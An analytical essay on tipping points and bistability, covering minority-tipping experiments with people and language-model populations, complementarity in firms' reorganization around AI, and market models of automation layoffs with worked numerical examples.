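In five groups this minority made up at most 21% of the participants. All five attempts failed, and in the final round only 6% of the other participants, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups the minority made up 25% to 31%, and each time at least 72% of the others switched. In one pair of groups, one extra member of the minority made the difference between failure and success.

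The payments give the game two stable states. If a share x of partners say "Mary", saying it earns 10x − 10(1 − x), or 20x − 10 cents, on average. The old name earns 10 − 20x cents. "Mary" therefore pays better only when more than half of partners say it, and either name is stable once everyone uses it. So the experiment measures how large a minority it takes to tip a group that has two stable states, but it does not show that human groups have them.

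A quarter can be enough, even though the ridge is at one half, because people remember only some of their encounters. Centola and colleagues assume that people use whichever name they have heard most often in their last 12 encounters, a rule that correctly predicted about 80% of actual choices. When a quarter of partners say "Mary", about 3% of people will by chance have heard it more often than the old name. They start saying it too, which makes it more likely that others will hear it. If c is the committed share, the share x of people who say "Mary" settles where:

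x = c + (1 − c) g(x)

Here g(x) is the chance that a person has heard "Mary" more often than the old name, with ties counting half. Solving the equation for a large group gives these values. The last column shows how many others would eventually say "Mary" as a direct result of one more person saying it.

| Committed minority | Others who say "Mary" | Direct followers per extra user |
|---|---|---|
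| 15% | 0.3% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.29 |
| 23% | 4.4% | 0.59 |
| 24% | 7.4% | 0.83 |
| 24.2% | 10% | 1 |

As the minority grows, the old convention disappears in a fold bifurcation at 24.2%. The simulations in the study's supplementary materials give the same threshold. The threshold rises with memory, from a little over 10% when people remember four encounters to about 40% when they remember 100.

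Recovery would slow before this fold, mostly as the minority grew from 20% to 24%. Nobody could have seen this in the experiment, because each group's minority stayed the same size throughout.

### A change that nearly everyone wanted

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups in which nobody had planted a minority. They brought 1,020 students into a laboratory in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In every period, each student met a random partner and chose blue or green. Blue paid better at first, so every group settled on it. Then, one by one and at random, students began to earn more from green, until nearly everyone would have been better off if the whole group had switched.

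Partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the group chose the other colour. The first people to try green therefore paid the most. Suppose that a share q of the group chooses green, that green is worth b more than blue to a student, and that the penalty is p times the share choosing the other colour. A student who picks green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q), so the expected penalty is p(1 − q)². For blue it is pq². The difference is p(1 − 2q), so green pays better when:

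q > ½ − b/(2p)

This is the tipping threshold that Andreoni and colleagues use, and it corresponds to the ridge. They varied it by changing b and p. In five other conditions, they kept it at 43% and changed something else.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
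| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Opinion poll during the game | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of 10 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The ratio of benefit to penalty accounted for most of the difference in the first three rows. Some students will take a loss now if they expect this to make the group switch sooner. The researchers estimated that the average student expected to speed up the switch by 1.7 periods. That student would still wait until 31% of the others had switched if the threshold was 43%, but would go first if it was 30% or 23%. Their model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows.

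The students who set their own penalties for switching chose high ones. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' summary of the final version, explains that students who still preferred blue set high penalties at first. Those who preferred green then did the same, to avoid a messy transition.

The poll and the public information worked without changing anyone's payments. They made it obvious that most people wanted green, so students could expect others to switch too. (VoxEU reports ten successes in these two conditions, while the working paper reports nine.) Faster news of others' choices helped much less, perhaps because would-be leaders quickly saw that hardly anyone was following.

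Most of the students who led the change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even in groups that eventually switched. They tended to be more willing to take risks and less fond of conforming.

### Is a quarter a general rule?

Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, compared about a dozen studies of how norms and behaviour spread, including both of these experiments. The average tipping point was 24% in models and 27% in experiments and observations, and individual tipping points ranged from about 10% to 43%.

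The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the review defines the tipping point as the share of adopters when adoption is accelerating fastest. Every S-shaped curve has such a moment. On the logistic curve, which has no tipping point, it comes when 21% have adopted. In the earlier example of a falling price, in which organizations ignore one another, it comes at 16%. This method would therefore produce a figure of roughly a quarter whether or not a minority had tipped anything. Everall and colleagues acknowledge that the measure needs a better theoretical justification, that their sample is small and that they neglected multiple stable states.

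Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value. People's existing preferences also matter. In an experiment with 1,400 participants, described in a talk at the University of Lausanne, some mixtures of preferences sharply limited the effect of a small intervention.

### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play the naming game with letters instead of names. Players gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch so, as with people, a letter earns more points only when more than half of partners use it. Each group had 24 or 48 copies of one model, and each copy could see only its last few encounters. All four models tested, which dated from 2023 and 2024, reached a shared convention.

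When the models could choose only between the letters Q and M, they had no significant preference at first. But they reacted differently to the same history when the two letters were swapped, and by the third encounter one model, Llama 3.1, chose M about 56% of the time. Groups therefore settled on M more often than on Q. Testing individual copies of the model before they had met any others would not have revealed this bias.

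The critical minority depended on both the model and the letter the group started on. In groups of Llama 3, a minority of 2%, or one agent in 48, could overturn a convention. In groups of Llama 2, it sometimes took a majority of 67%. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q switched to M with no committed agents. For them, Q was either not a stable state or had such a small basin of attraction that ordinary randomness could move the group out of it. The same payoffs can therefore produce two durable conventions with one model and only one with another.

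In groups this small, chance also affects the result, so a single critical share can be misleading. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) therefore runs each case 200 times and looks for the smallest minority that succeeds in at least half of them. It also varies whether the committed agents are the best-connected ones.

These results do not show that language models are good stand-ins for people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites assessments that found language models' behaviour in social simulations inconsistent and biased. The results apply more directly where AI agents make the choices themselves, for example when they agree on a format for exchanging orders.

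### A network game for AI agents

The game in *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a price and private values, whereas letters have no merits of their own. Fifty agents based on GPT-5 had to forecast how many of them would take part in an activity. Each agent had a different private value for taking part, between 0 and 49. Its payoff was that value plus either 0.25 or 0.75 for every other participant, minus the price. Liu and colleagues compared the forecasts with the equilibrium, the number of agents that would take part if everyone expected that number.

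The agents forecast too few participants at low prices and too many at high prices, and they kept disagreeing with one another. If they acted on these forecasts, participation would respond less to price than the theory predicts, which would make a sudden jump less likely.

In some conditions the agents also saw what had happened in earlier rounds. When past participation had moved steadily up or down, a longer history brought their forecasts closer to the equilibrium. When it had moved back and forth, the history drove the forecasts further apart.

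This dependence on history does not show that there are two stable states. The agents' private values are one unit apart, so each extra expected participant makes the activity worthwhile for at most 0.75 others. Apart from rounding, each price therefore has only one equilibrium. A second stable equilibrium would require a network effect stronger than 1 per participant, which Liu and colleagues did not test. The way the agents use their history could also create a second stable level, but showing that would require groups that stayed at different participation levels at the same price.

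### From names to AI systems

Unlike names, AI has a cost and a quality, and these can change the critical share substantially. Centola and colleagues simulated people who valued a match on the new name twice as much as a match on the old one, and a minority of less than 10% was then enough to tip the group. The equation above gives just under 10% for these values, and about 42% if a match on the old name is worth twice as much instead. The figure of a quarter applies when the two options are equally good, which will rarely be true of AI and people.

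The incentives to match are also much stronger in the laboratory. Participants lost money whenever they differed from a partner, whereas a company that schedules its deliveries by hand can usually do business with one that uses AI. The experiments are more relevant where differing from others creates difficulties, such as when an agency must justify an unusual decision in court.

Real early adopters are also less committed than the minorities in the experiments. A firm that tries AI may drop it after a bad year and stop pushing others towards it. The closest equivalents to a committed minority are AI developers that use their own products, agencies ordered to use AI, and firms that have dismissed the staff who used to do the work. Organizations that refuse on principle to delegate to AI could play the same role in the other direction.

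The experiments also differ from delegation to AI in how often participants decide. The naming games lasted about 45 rounds on average after the minority appeared. A board or ministry that reconsidered once a year whether to delegate a function would need about 45 years to make as many decisions. But it could study dozens of other organizations before each decision, while a participant in the game learned about one partner at a time.

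The students who stayed with blue may be the most useful comparison for delegation to AI. Organizations could likewise keep delegating a function after most of them had come to prefer human work, if each expected to lose a lot by being the first to stop. The success of the poll suggests that publishing organizations' actual preferences could then matter more than rewarding the first to stop.

None of these experiments tested whether recovery slowed before a group tipped. Andreoni and colleagues propose their game for testing early warning signals, and it is well suited because preferences change gradually. Smaldino and Marghetis found such signals before sudden collective shifts in simulations. Falmagne and Stephenson (2024), in *Interpretable Early Warning Signals in Large Human Groups, using Machine Learning*, looked for them among real people in a large online game.

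## Does reorganizing a firm around AI create two stable ways of working?

The practices inside a single firm may have to match one another, as people had to in the laboratory games, so a firm could stay with its old way of working even if no other firm influenced it. An insurer that buys AI to assess claims gains little if employees still check every claim as they did before. If it cuts the department to a small team for difficult cases but doesn't buy the AI, claims pile up.

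### When neither change pays alone

Suppose the insurer's yearly profit would change by these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| | Work organized as before | Work reorganized |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | −2 |
| AI | −2 | 3 |

AI lowers profit by 2 in a firm that has not reorganized, but raises it by 5, from −2 to 3, in one that has. Economists call practices complementary when adopting one raises the gain from adopting another. In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) used this idea to explain why mass production was giving way to flexible factories that made many products and responded quickly to the market. Advanced equipment and new forms of organization arrived together because each made the other more worthwhile.

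The mathematical name for this property is supermodularity. For two yes-or-no practices it means:

profit(both) + profit(neither) ≥ profit(first only) + profit(second only)

In the example, the left side is 3 and the right side is −4. If an outside change makes one complementary practice more attractive and none less so, the best choice never involves less of any of them, so the practices tend to change together. Milgrom and Roberts's method does not require profit to vary smoothly or to have a single peak, so it suits yes-or-no decisions, where a firm that only takes the next profitable step can stop at a peak that is not the highest.

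But complementary practices create two peaks only if adopting either one alone loses money. If each practice earned 1 alone and the two earned 3 together, they would still be complementary, but the insurer could get to 3 one profitable step at a time.

### One decision-maker or several

An insurer that tests one change at a time stays at a payoff of 0, because either change alone lowers the payoff by 2. Making both raises it to 3. If the same person controls both decisions, 0 is only a local peak, and the insurer can leave it as soon as that person considers the two changes together. The shift will be abrupt, but only the insurer's own way of searching prevents it.

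The case is different if separate parties control the two decisions. Suppose the claims department decides about AI, the personnel department decides about reorganization, and both want to maximize the insurer's profit. Neither will change if it expects the other not to, and once both have changed, neither wants to go back. There are therefore two stable equilibria even though both departments have the same goal. The claims department should buy AI only if it thinks the chance that personnel will reorganize is above 2/7, or about 29%.

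A chief executive can order both departments to move, but nobody can usually give such an order to separate firms. Suppose many hospitals and insurers deal with one another, and each earns the amounts in the table depending on whether its partner has changed too. A hospital then gains from changing once more than 29% of insurers have, and the same holds for insurers. With nobody coordinating them, both sides could stay with the old system indefinitely. Bistability is therefore more plausible across a supply chain than inside one firm. (Firms can also affect one another through demand, since one firm's employees are other firms' customers.)

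### What happens as AI improves

If AI improves and adds an extra amount a to profit wherever the insurer uses it, AI alone pays a − 2, and both changes together pay 3 + a. Once a exceeds 2, AI pays even without reorganization, and the old peak disappears. The cautious insurer then buys AI, and reorganizes too because doing so now adds another 5.

| How the insurer changes | Adopts both when a rises above | Drops both when a falls below |
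|---|---|---|
| One practice at a time | 2 | −5 |
| Both practices together | −3 | −3 |

The first row shows hysteresis, meaning that when a is between −5 and 2, the cautious insurer can be in either state, depending on its past. An insurer that considers both changes together has no such range unless the change itself is expensive. So the same technology and profits can produce either one or two lasting ways of working, depending on how the firm makes decisions.

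Nothing in either row has to slow down before the change. The cautious insurer's use of AI is zero until a passes 2. An observer couldn't time the recovery from a small disturbance, because the smallest possible disturbance is the adoption of a whole practice. If a manager bought the AI too early, with a at 0, dropping it would raise profit by 2 but reorganizing would raise it by 5, so the mistake might lead the insurer to reorganize rather than drop the AI.

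Slowing down could reappear if the insurer can adopt AI gradually. Suppose it tries AI on 10% of claims, then winds the trial down at a speed proportional to the loss on each claim. Winding it down takes twenty times as long when a is 1.9 as when a is 0. An observer with records of abandoned trials might notice that firms were taking longer to end them. A firm that cancels unprofitable projects at its annual review would not show this trend.

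### Why AI can disrupt the rest of an organization

The example assumes that AI loses money on its own. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, give a reason it might. In their model, a retailer decides what to recommend to a customer and what to keep in stock. Without AI, the person who recommends products doesn't know what each customer wants and always suggests the bestseller. That suggestion is often wrong, but the person in charge of stock knows to expect it. AI makes the recommendations accurate and therefore varied, so they no longer match the stock.

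How much this matters depends on whether the retailer is modular, meaning that each decision has value even if the other goes wrong. Amazon is fairly modular, since a customer may buy a second-best product if it is available and convenient. Stitch Fix is not modular, because it chooses clothes and sends them to customers, who return what they don't want.

To see the effect, suppose that the bestseller is the right choice half the time. In a fully modular retailer, a correct recommendation is worth 2 and matching stock is worth 1. In a fully integrated one, the two are worth 5 together and nothing apart. A message from one employee to the other costs 0.2. The formulas in the model then give these average returns, before the cost of any system:

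| | Modular retailer | Integrated retailer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| AI, no communication | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| AI and communication | 2.9 | 4.9 |

AI alone helps the modular retailer but not the integrated one. The integrated retailer gains the most if it also changes its communication. Changing communication alone is worthless, because without AI there is no new information to pass on. If the AI costs 1 and the communication system 0.5, the integrated retailer loses money on either one alone but gains 0.9 from both. The insurer's table shows the same pattern. Agrawal and colleagues compare complete arrangements but do not model how a retailer gets from one to another.

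Interdependence can also spread a change over decades. AEI's *To understand AI adoption, focus on the interdependencies* recounts how AT&T replaced its telephone operators with automatic switchboards. Call switching was connected to nearly everything else the company did, and the last stage of the replacement alone took twenty years. Even in a single company with one management, then, lumpy decisions need not add up to a sudden change.

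### Steps that AI should take over together

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) develops the same idea in more detail, treating a job as a sequence of steps. If AI does a single step, a worker has to check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, the worker checks only the last one, but the whole chain has to be repeated if any step fails. The worker's expected time on a chain is the time needed to check its last step, divided by the probability that every step succeeds.

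In one of their examples, the first step takes a person 25 minutes (the unit is added here). AI succeeds at it 95% of the time, but checking its work also takes 25 minutes. The second step takes a person 6 minutes, and AI succeeds only 30% of the time. The third takes a person 8 minutes, while AI succeeds 90% of the time and its work takes 4 minutes to check. If each step is considered separately, only the third should go to AI. The middle two rows below apply their formula to arrangements they do not report for this example.

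| Steps done by AI | Expected worker time |
|---|---|
| Third only | 35.4 minutes |
| First and third | 36.8 minutes |
| Second and third | 39.8 minutes |
| All three | 15.6 minutes |

A firm that tried handing over one more step to AI at a time would stop at 35.4 minutes, although handing over two more together would cut the time by more than half. AI is bad at the second step, but if it does that step too, the firm doesn't have to check the first.

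By the same formula, a firm that compares all arrangements switches once AI succeeds at the second step about 12% of the time. A firm that changes one step at a time doesn't switch until that rate reaches 43%, and then would switch back only if it fell to about 11%. Demirer and colleagues assume that firms always find the cheapest arrangement, so firms in their model switch and switch back at the same success rate.

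The model does have sudden changes in the value of improving AI. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until AI quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.5. It then gives AI the easy step, and at about 0.92 it gives AI both. Just before the second switch, an improvement of 0.01 saves about 0.05 minutes. Just after it, the same improvement saves more than a minute, from a total of about 10 minutes. Extrapolating from the firm's earlier gains would therefore badly underestimate the later ones. But if AI got worse, the firm would return to its old arrangement at the same quality level at which it had left it.

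Other recent models also produce lumpy change, for different reasons:

- In Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, automating one task frees workers to focus on the rest, which changes the gain from automating those. Firms may need to automate several tasks at once even though AI improves smoothly.
- In *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks of a group therefore achieves little, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the others. Automating the remainder achieves more.
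- Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that the content of jobs mostly shifts smoothly as technology improves, with abrupt reorganization when the number of separate jobs changes or when standard interfaces appear.

Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of what AI can do with records of what people use Anthropic's models for. They took the order of steps from documented business processes and, for a wider range of occupations, from a language model. AI did neighbouring steps more often than expected by chance, which fits the idea of chains. Similar steps were also more likely to go to AI in workflows where AI did the steps next to them. These results don't show that firms are stuck on a lower peak. They are evidence of complementarity, though neighbouring steps may also share data or software that makes AI easier to use for all of them.

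### What ChatGPT records show about firms

More direct evidence on how firms use AI comes from ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, OpenAI's product for organizations. In *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, followed organizations that adopted the product between January 2024 and March 2026. To study who used it and for what, they examined over 17 million messages from 1,764 organizations six months after adoption. They also compared 417 US public companies that used the product with 11,784 that did not appear to.

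The amount of text the product generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organizations that had already adopted by June 2025, it grew almost fourfold, so about half the growth came from existing customers. This is consistent with firms first buying AI and then gradually finding more uses for it.

However, use accelerated in early 2026 in every group of adopters, regardless of when they adopted the product. If each firm had needed a certain amount of time to reorganize, earlier adopters should have accelerated earlier. The shared timing suggests an outside cause, such as better models. Better models could have pushed many firms past a reorganization threshold at once, but longer answers would also have increased the amount of text. The study did not measure changes in how firms organize work.

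Adopters had median revenue of $2.3 billion, against $210 million for other public companies. They had also invested more in their organizations beforehand. Chatterji and colleagues estimated each company's accumulated spending on sales and administration as of 2021, a rough measure of organizational capability. Companies with about 2.7 times as much of this accumulated spending per employee were 2 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year, after accounting for size, industry and several financial measures. When technology and research-intensive industries were excluded, the estimate fell to 1 point and was no longer statistically significant. The pattern is consistent with organizational investment and AI being complements, but well-managed companies may also adopt new technologies of all kinds earlier.

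### Did remote work prepare firms for AI?

In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) uses the pandemic to try to separate cause from correlation. Firms that moved to remote work bought digital systems and hired people to run them, which might have made generative AI easier to adopt later. Using nearly all US online job postings, Schubert measures each firm's share of remote jobs in 2021 and most of 2022, and its share of postings that mentioned generative AI in the year to September 2024.

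Firms that like new technology might adopt both remote work and generative AI. Schubert therefore used differences in remote work that came from competition for workers. If two firms had jobs equally suited to remote work, the one located among other employers that could offer it was under more pressure to offer it too. When this pressure raised the share of remote postings by 10 percentage points, the share of postings mentioning generative AI rose by 0.4 percentage points across firms. The effect was 0.7 points in a comparison of occupations within the same firm.

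These effects are very large compared with the average share, which was about 0.1%. They held up when Schubert used commuting times instead of competition, or left out San Jose, San Francisco and Seattle. Excluding technology companies halved the effect across firms but barely changed the effect within firms. Firms that later ordered staff back to the office responded more strongly, which Schubert interprets to mean that they used AI to escape the difficulties of remote work. Reusable investments are therefore probably not the whole explanation.

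The study is good evidence that a firm's past affects its use of AI. Bistability would also make the past matter, but this evidence isn't enough to establish it. In Schubert's model, earlier investments lower the cost of AI, and each firm makes the best choice given what it already owns. A firm without those investments adopts later, once AI is valuable enough to cover the higher cost. The pandemic's effect could therefore disappear as other firms catch up.

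### Two groups of firms or a continuous spread?

The available data on firms' AI use look more like a continuous spread, with most firms at the low end, than two separate groups. If firms had two stable ways of working, one might expect many with little AI, many reorganized around it and few in between. In the Census Bureau survey behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to assist with tasks, not to replace them or create new ones. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. About one in ten businesses responded to the survey, so these figures are approximate.

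None of the three studies tested for two separate groups with a gap between them. In Schubert's data, most firms never mention generative AI, while a few mention it in more than a tenth of their postings. The average firm had only 194 postings, so at a rate of 0.1% it would be expected to mention generative AI in about 0.2 of them. Most firms would therefore show zero even if all were equally likely to mention it. Chatterji and colleagues compare heavy and light users of ChatGPT, but they created those groups by splitting the sample at the median.

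Differences between new and established firms are more suggestive. *AI-Native Firms* compares startups built around AI with other startups of the same age and industry. The AI-native startups were 25% smaller and had flatter hierarchies, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were about 15% lower. Wharton Generative AI Labs (2026) interviewed people at 20 game studios and found that only three were organized fully around AI, all of them from the start. Established studios may be stuck at a local optimum, or they may just need more time to reorganize, but three studios are too few to tell.

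Even a clear split of firms into two groups would not prove bistability. Law firms and building companies could form two groups because AI suits one kind of work better, with a single best arrangement for each. Similar firms could also split temporarily. In the model of chained steps, firms with slightly different workflows reorganize at different levels of AI quality, so some switch before others, but all would switch eventually. Bistability could also exist without two visible groups, since nearly all firms could still be in the old state.

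A better test is to give similar firms different histories and see whether the difference lasts under the same conditions. *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, did the first part by teaching a randomly chosen group how other firms had reorganized production around AI. These startups found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest, with the largest gains among the most successful. Since information alone changed how they worked, many had apparently overlooked better arrangements already available to them. If the other startups caught up after receiving the same information, their old way of working would have reflected a lack of knowledge rather than a second stable state.

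## Can firms trap one another in automation through the market?

When a firm replaces staff with AI, the people it lays off have less to spend, so other firms lose sales. Two models published in 2026 include this effect but produce different results. In one, each firm gains by automating regardless of what the others do, and all of them end up worse off. In the other, a region's firms can settle on either keeping their staff or replacing them, and both outcomes are self-sustaining.

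### When automating always pays

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a sector whose firms share its sales equally. Workers spend part of their wages on the sector's products, and in the basic version owners spend nothing on them. A firm that automates keeps all the wages it saves but bears only its own share of the sales lost when workers have less to spend.

Suppose there are ten firms. A worker costs $100 a day, AI does the same job for $40, and each lost job cuts the sector's sales by $80. A firm that automates a job saves $60 and loses $8 in sales, so it gains $52. If the other nine each automate a job too, their layoffs cost it another $72:

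| Effect on the firm's daily profit, per job | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its worker | 0 | −$72 |
| The firm automates | +$52 | −$20 |

A firm gains $52 by automating in either column, so every firm automates and each loses $20. An agreement to hold back would not last, because each firm would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that firms foresee all of this, but foresight does not prevent the loss.

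The lost sales are a harmful externality, a cost that a decision-maker imposes on others and ignores. Bistability through the market needs strategic complementarity, meaning that one firm's gain from automating rises when others automate. Here the other nine firms can make this firm much poorer by automating, but they cannot change the $52 it gains by automating, so there is only one equilibrium.

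In this example, firms automate as soon as AI costs less than $92 a day, although as a group they would benefit only if it cost less than $20. They all switch at $92 and would all switch back if the cost rose above $92 again, so the sudden change could be mistaken for a tipping point. In the fuller version of the model, each further task is harder to automate than the last, so automation rises gradually as AI gets cheaper. If firms closed a fixed fraction of the gap to their preferred level of automation each year, they would recover from disturbances equally fast at every AI price.

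More competition makes the problem worse. With a hundred firms, each would bear only 80 cents of the $80, whereas a monopolist would bear all of it and so would keep its workers. AI that also raises output adds to the pressure to automate, because each firm hopes to take sales from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when all of them try.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. In the example, the tax would be $72 per job, equal to the sales that other firms lose when one firm automates a job. It would have to stay in place, since firms would automate again without it, but it could shrink if the revenue helped displaced workers move into equally well-paid jobs. They say that falling profits during mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap, but that too few workers have been displaced so far for this to show.

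### When a team pays only if others keep theirs

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region of law offices, design studios and similar firms that all already use AI. Each firm either keeps a full team of specialists to work with the AI or lets the AI displace a share d of the team.

A full team improves the service, so clients pay more for it. After AI fees, a firm with a full team keeps a larger share of each dollar of sales than an automated firm does, and this difference is the margin advantage, κ. But the team's payroll, K, stays the same whether business is good or bad, while AI fees rise and fall with the number of orders.

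The firms affect one another through local spending. Workers spend a share μ of their wages in the region, but AI fees go to a supplier elsewhere, and in the basic version profits go to outside owners. If a share x of firms keep their full teams, each firm's sales are:

M(x) = M(1) − μdK(1 − x)

M(1) is what a firm sells when every firm keeps its team. The yearly gain from keeping a full team is then:

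G(x) = κM(x) − dK

The first term is the extra margin on the firm's sales, and the second is the payroll that automation would save. Sales rise with x, so the gain from keeping a team also rises.

Suppose a full team costs $1 million a year, and a firm sells $2 million when all firms keep their teams. Workers spend half their wages locally, and automation displaces 72% of a team. After AI fees, a firm keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales with a full team and 40 cents without one, a margin advantage of 0.4. Its yearly figures are:

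| | All other firms keep their teams | All other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $2,000,000 | $1,640,000 |
| Profit with a full team | $600,000 | $312,000 |
| Profit if automated | $520,000 | $376,000 |

A firm earns $80,000 more by keeping its team than by automating when the others keep theirs, but $64,000 less when the others have automated. Both outcomes are stable, although every firm earns far more when all keep their teams. The two choices are equally profitable when about 44% of firms keep their teams. Above that share, firms that have automated find it profitable to rebuild their teams, and below it, the remaining firms automate too.

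In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm loses the same amount from its rivals' layoffs whether or not it has automated. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a lost dollar of sales reduces profit by 80 cents at a firm with a full team but by only 40 cents at an automated firm, so a shrinking market changes which choice is more profitable.

Both outcomes are stable when d lies between two limits. With q as the ratio of sales to payroll when every firm keeps its team, here 2, the limits are:

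κq/(1 + κμ) and κq

In the example, the two thresholds are about 67% and 80%. If automation displaces less than 67% of a team, it saves too little payroll to be worthwhile even in a poor market. If it displaces more than 80%, it pays even in a good market, so firms are back to the case where automating always pays.

The remedy depends on the number of stable states. In the example, suppose firms consider only current profits and can rebuild a team at no cost. Paying each firm with a full team slightly more than $64,000 a year would then start a recovery in a fully automated region. The payments could end once 44% of firms had rebuilt their teams. Automated firms could fund them, so no public money would be needed.

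### How easily the second outcome disappears

The range from 67% to 80% depends heavily on the margin advantage. In the basic model, that advantage cannot exceed the share of sales that an automated firm spends on AI, so an advantage of 0.4 requires the firm to pay at least 40% of its sales to the AI supplier. With an advantage of 0.1 and everything else unchanged, both outcomes are stable only if automation displaces between 19% and 20% of a team.

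The example also assumes that wages stay the same after most of the specialists lose their jobs. Banerjee and Wang show that falling wages narrow the range by making it cheaper to rebuild a team. At 72% displacement, a wage about 10% lower in the automated region would be enough to make rebuilding profitable, even allowing for the spending that the lower wage removes. New jobs also narrow the range. If displaced workers quickly replaced half of their lost earnings and kept spending them locally, the lower limit would rise from 67% to 73%, and at 72% all firms would keep their teams.

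If residents owned the firms and spent their profits as workers spend wages, the range would widen to between 60% and 80%, assuming the same margins and ratio of sales to payroll. The money saved on payroll would stay in the region, but AI fees would still leave it, and each dollar lost this way would also reduce local owners' spending. A country with its own AI suppliers would keep some of the fees, so the trap should be weaker there, unless the people who receive the money spend less of it than workers do.

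Neither model estimates these quantities from data. Most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect of AI on employment, so AI layoffs had probably removed little spending by then.

### Two stable states and no slowing down

Banerjee and Wang's simplest rule for how firms adjust gives each firm chances to reorganize at random times, at an average rate ρ. When its chance comes, the firm picks whichever option currently earns more. Above the dividing share, every firm that gets a chance chooses a full team:

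dx/dt = ρ(1 − x)

Below it, every such firm automates:

dx/dt = −ρx

Suppose firms get one chance a year on average, all have full teams, and a scare makes a few of them automate. The share of firms without a full team then shrinks at rate ρ, so it halves in about eight months. This time doesn't depend on d. As AI learns to do more of the team's work, the example changes as follows:

| Share of a team that AI displaces | Dividing share | Profit a firm loses by automating alone | Time until a small disturbance halves |
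|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 12% | $120,000 | 8 months |
| 72% | 44% | $80,000 | 8 months |
| 76% | 74% | $40,000 | 8 months |
| 79% | 94% | $10,000 | 8 months |

When d reaches 80%, the dividing share reaches 100%, and keeping teams is no longer a stable outcome. Every firm then automates at its next chance, so half the teams are gone after eight months. Without a subsidy, they would return only if d fell below 67%. The region therefore has two stable states, a slow driver that can remove one of them, and hysteresis, but recovery does not slow as the collapse approaches.

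Firms respond to which option earns more and ignore how much more, so recovery doesn't slow. An advantage of $10,000 brings back as many teams per month as one of $120,000. The good outcome still becomes less resilient, since a smaller group of automating firms can push the region over the dividing line. The profit a firm would lose by automating alone is a better measure to watch than the speed of recovery, because it falls steadily towards zero.

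Banerjee and Wang add that if firms look ahead, the same starting share can lead to either outcome, because firms automate if they expect demand to shrink and rebuild if they expect it to grow.

### What differences between firms would change

Identical firms all change their minds at the same dividing share, but real firms differ. One law office may have clients who insist on a human lawyer, while another struggles to recruit. Banerjee and Wang let the cost of keeping a team vary between firms. If F(G) is the fraction of firms whose extra cost is below G, the share that keep their teams settles where x = F(G(x)). With the same random chances to reorganize:

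dx/dt = ρ[F(G(x)) − x]

This has the same form as the conformity model, so the recovery rate is ρ times (1 minus the slope of F(G(x))). Some firms are now close to indifferent about automating, and the loss of a few teams elsewhere is enough to make them automate too.

Suppose the differences average zero and follow a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of $30,000 a year. The state in which most firms keep their teams then changes as follows:

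| Share of a team that AI displaces | Firms that keep their teams | Time until a small disturbance halves |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | almost 100% | 8 months |
| 72% | 99% | 9 months |
| 74% | 96% | 12 months |
| 74.5% | 94% | 16 months |
| 74.8% | 91% | 28 months |
| 74.9% | 87% | never, at this rate |

The last row shows a true fold, and recovery slows before it, though mostly at the very end. The differences between firms that restore this warning also make bistability less likely. They narrow the range of displacement with two stable states from 67–80% to about 71–75%. At 72% displacement, the state in which most firms automate disappears once the standard deviation exceeds about $46,000. Above about $66,000, little more than 3% of a firm's sales, there is only one stable state at any level of displacement. Firms in different lines of business probably differ by more than that. If so, the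 share of firms with full teams would decline without a jump as AI improved, and recovery could still slow on the way.

### Does competition force delegation on firms and states?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind competitors who accept it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of firms that insist on strict human oversight. If they are right, anyone who holds out alone is at a disadvantage. But that is true in both market models, so it can't settle whether there are one or two stable states. The answer also depends on whether a firm or country would delegate if it were sure that its rivals would not.

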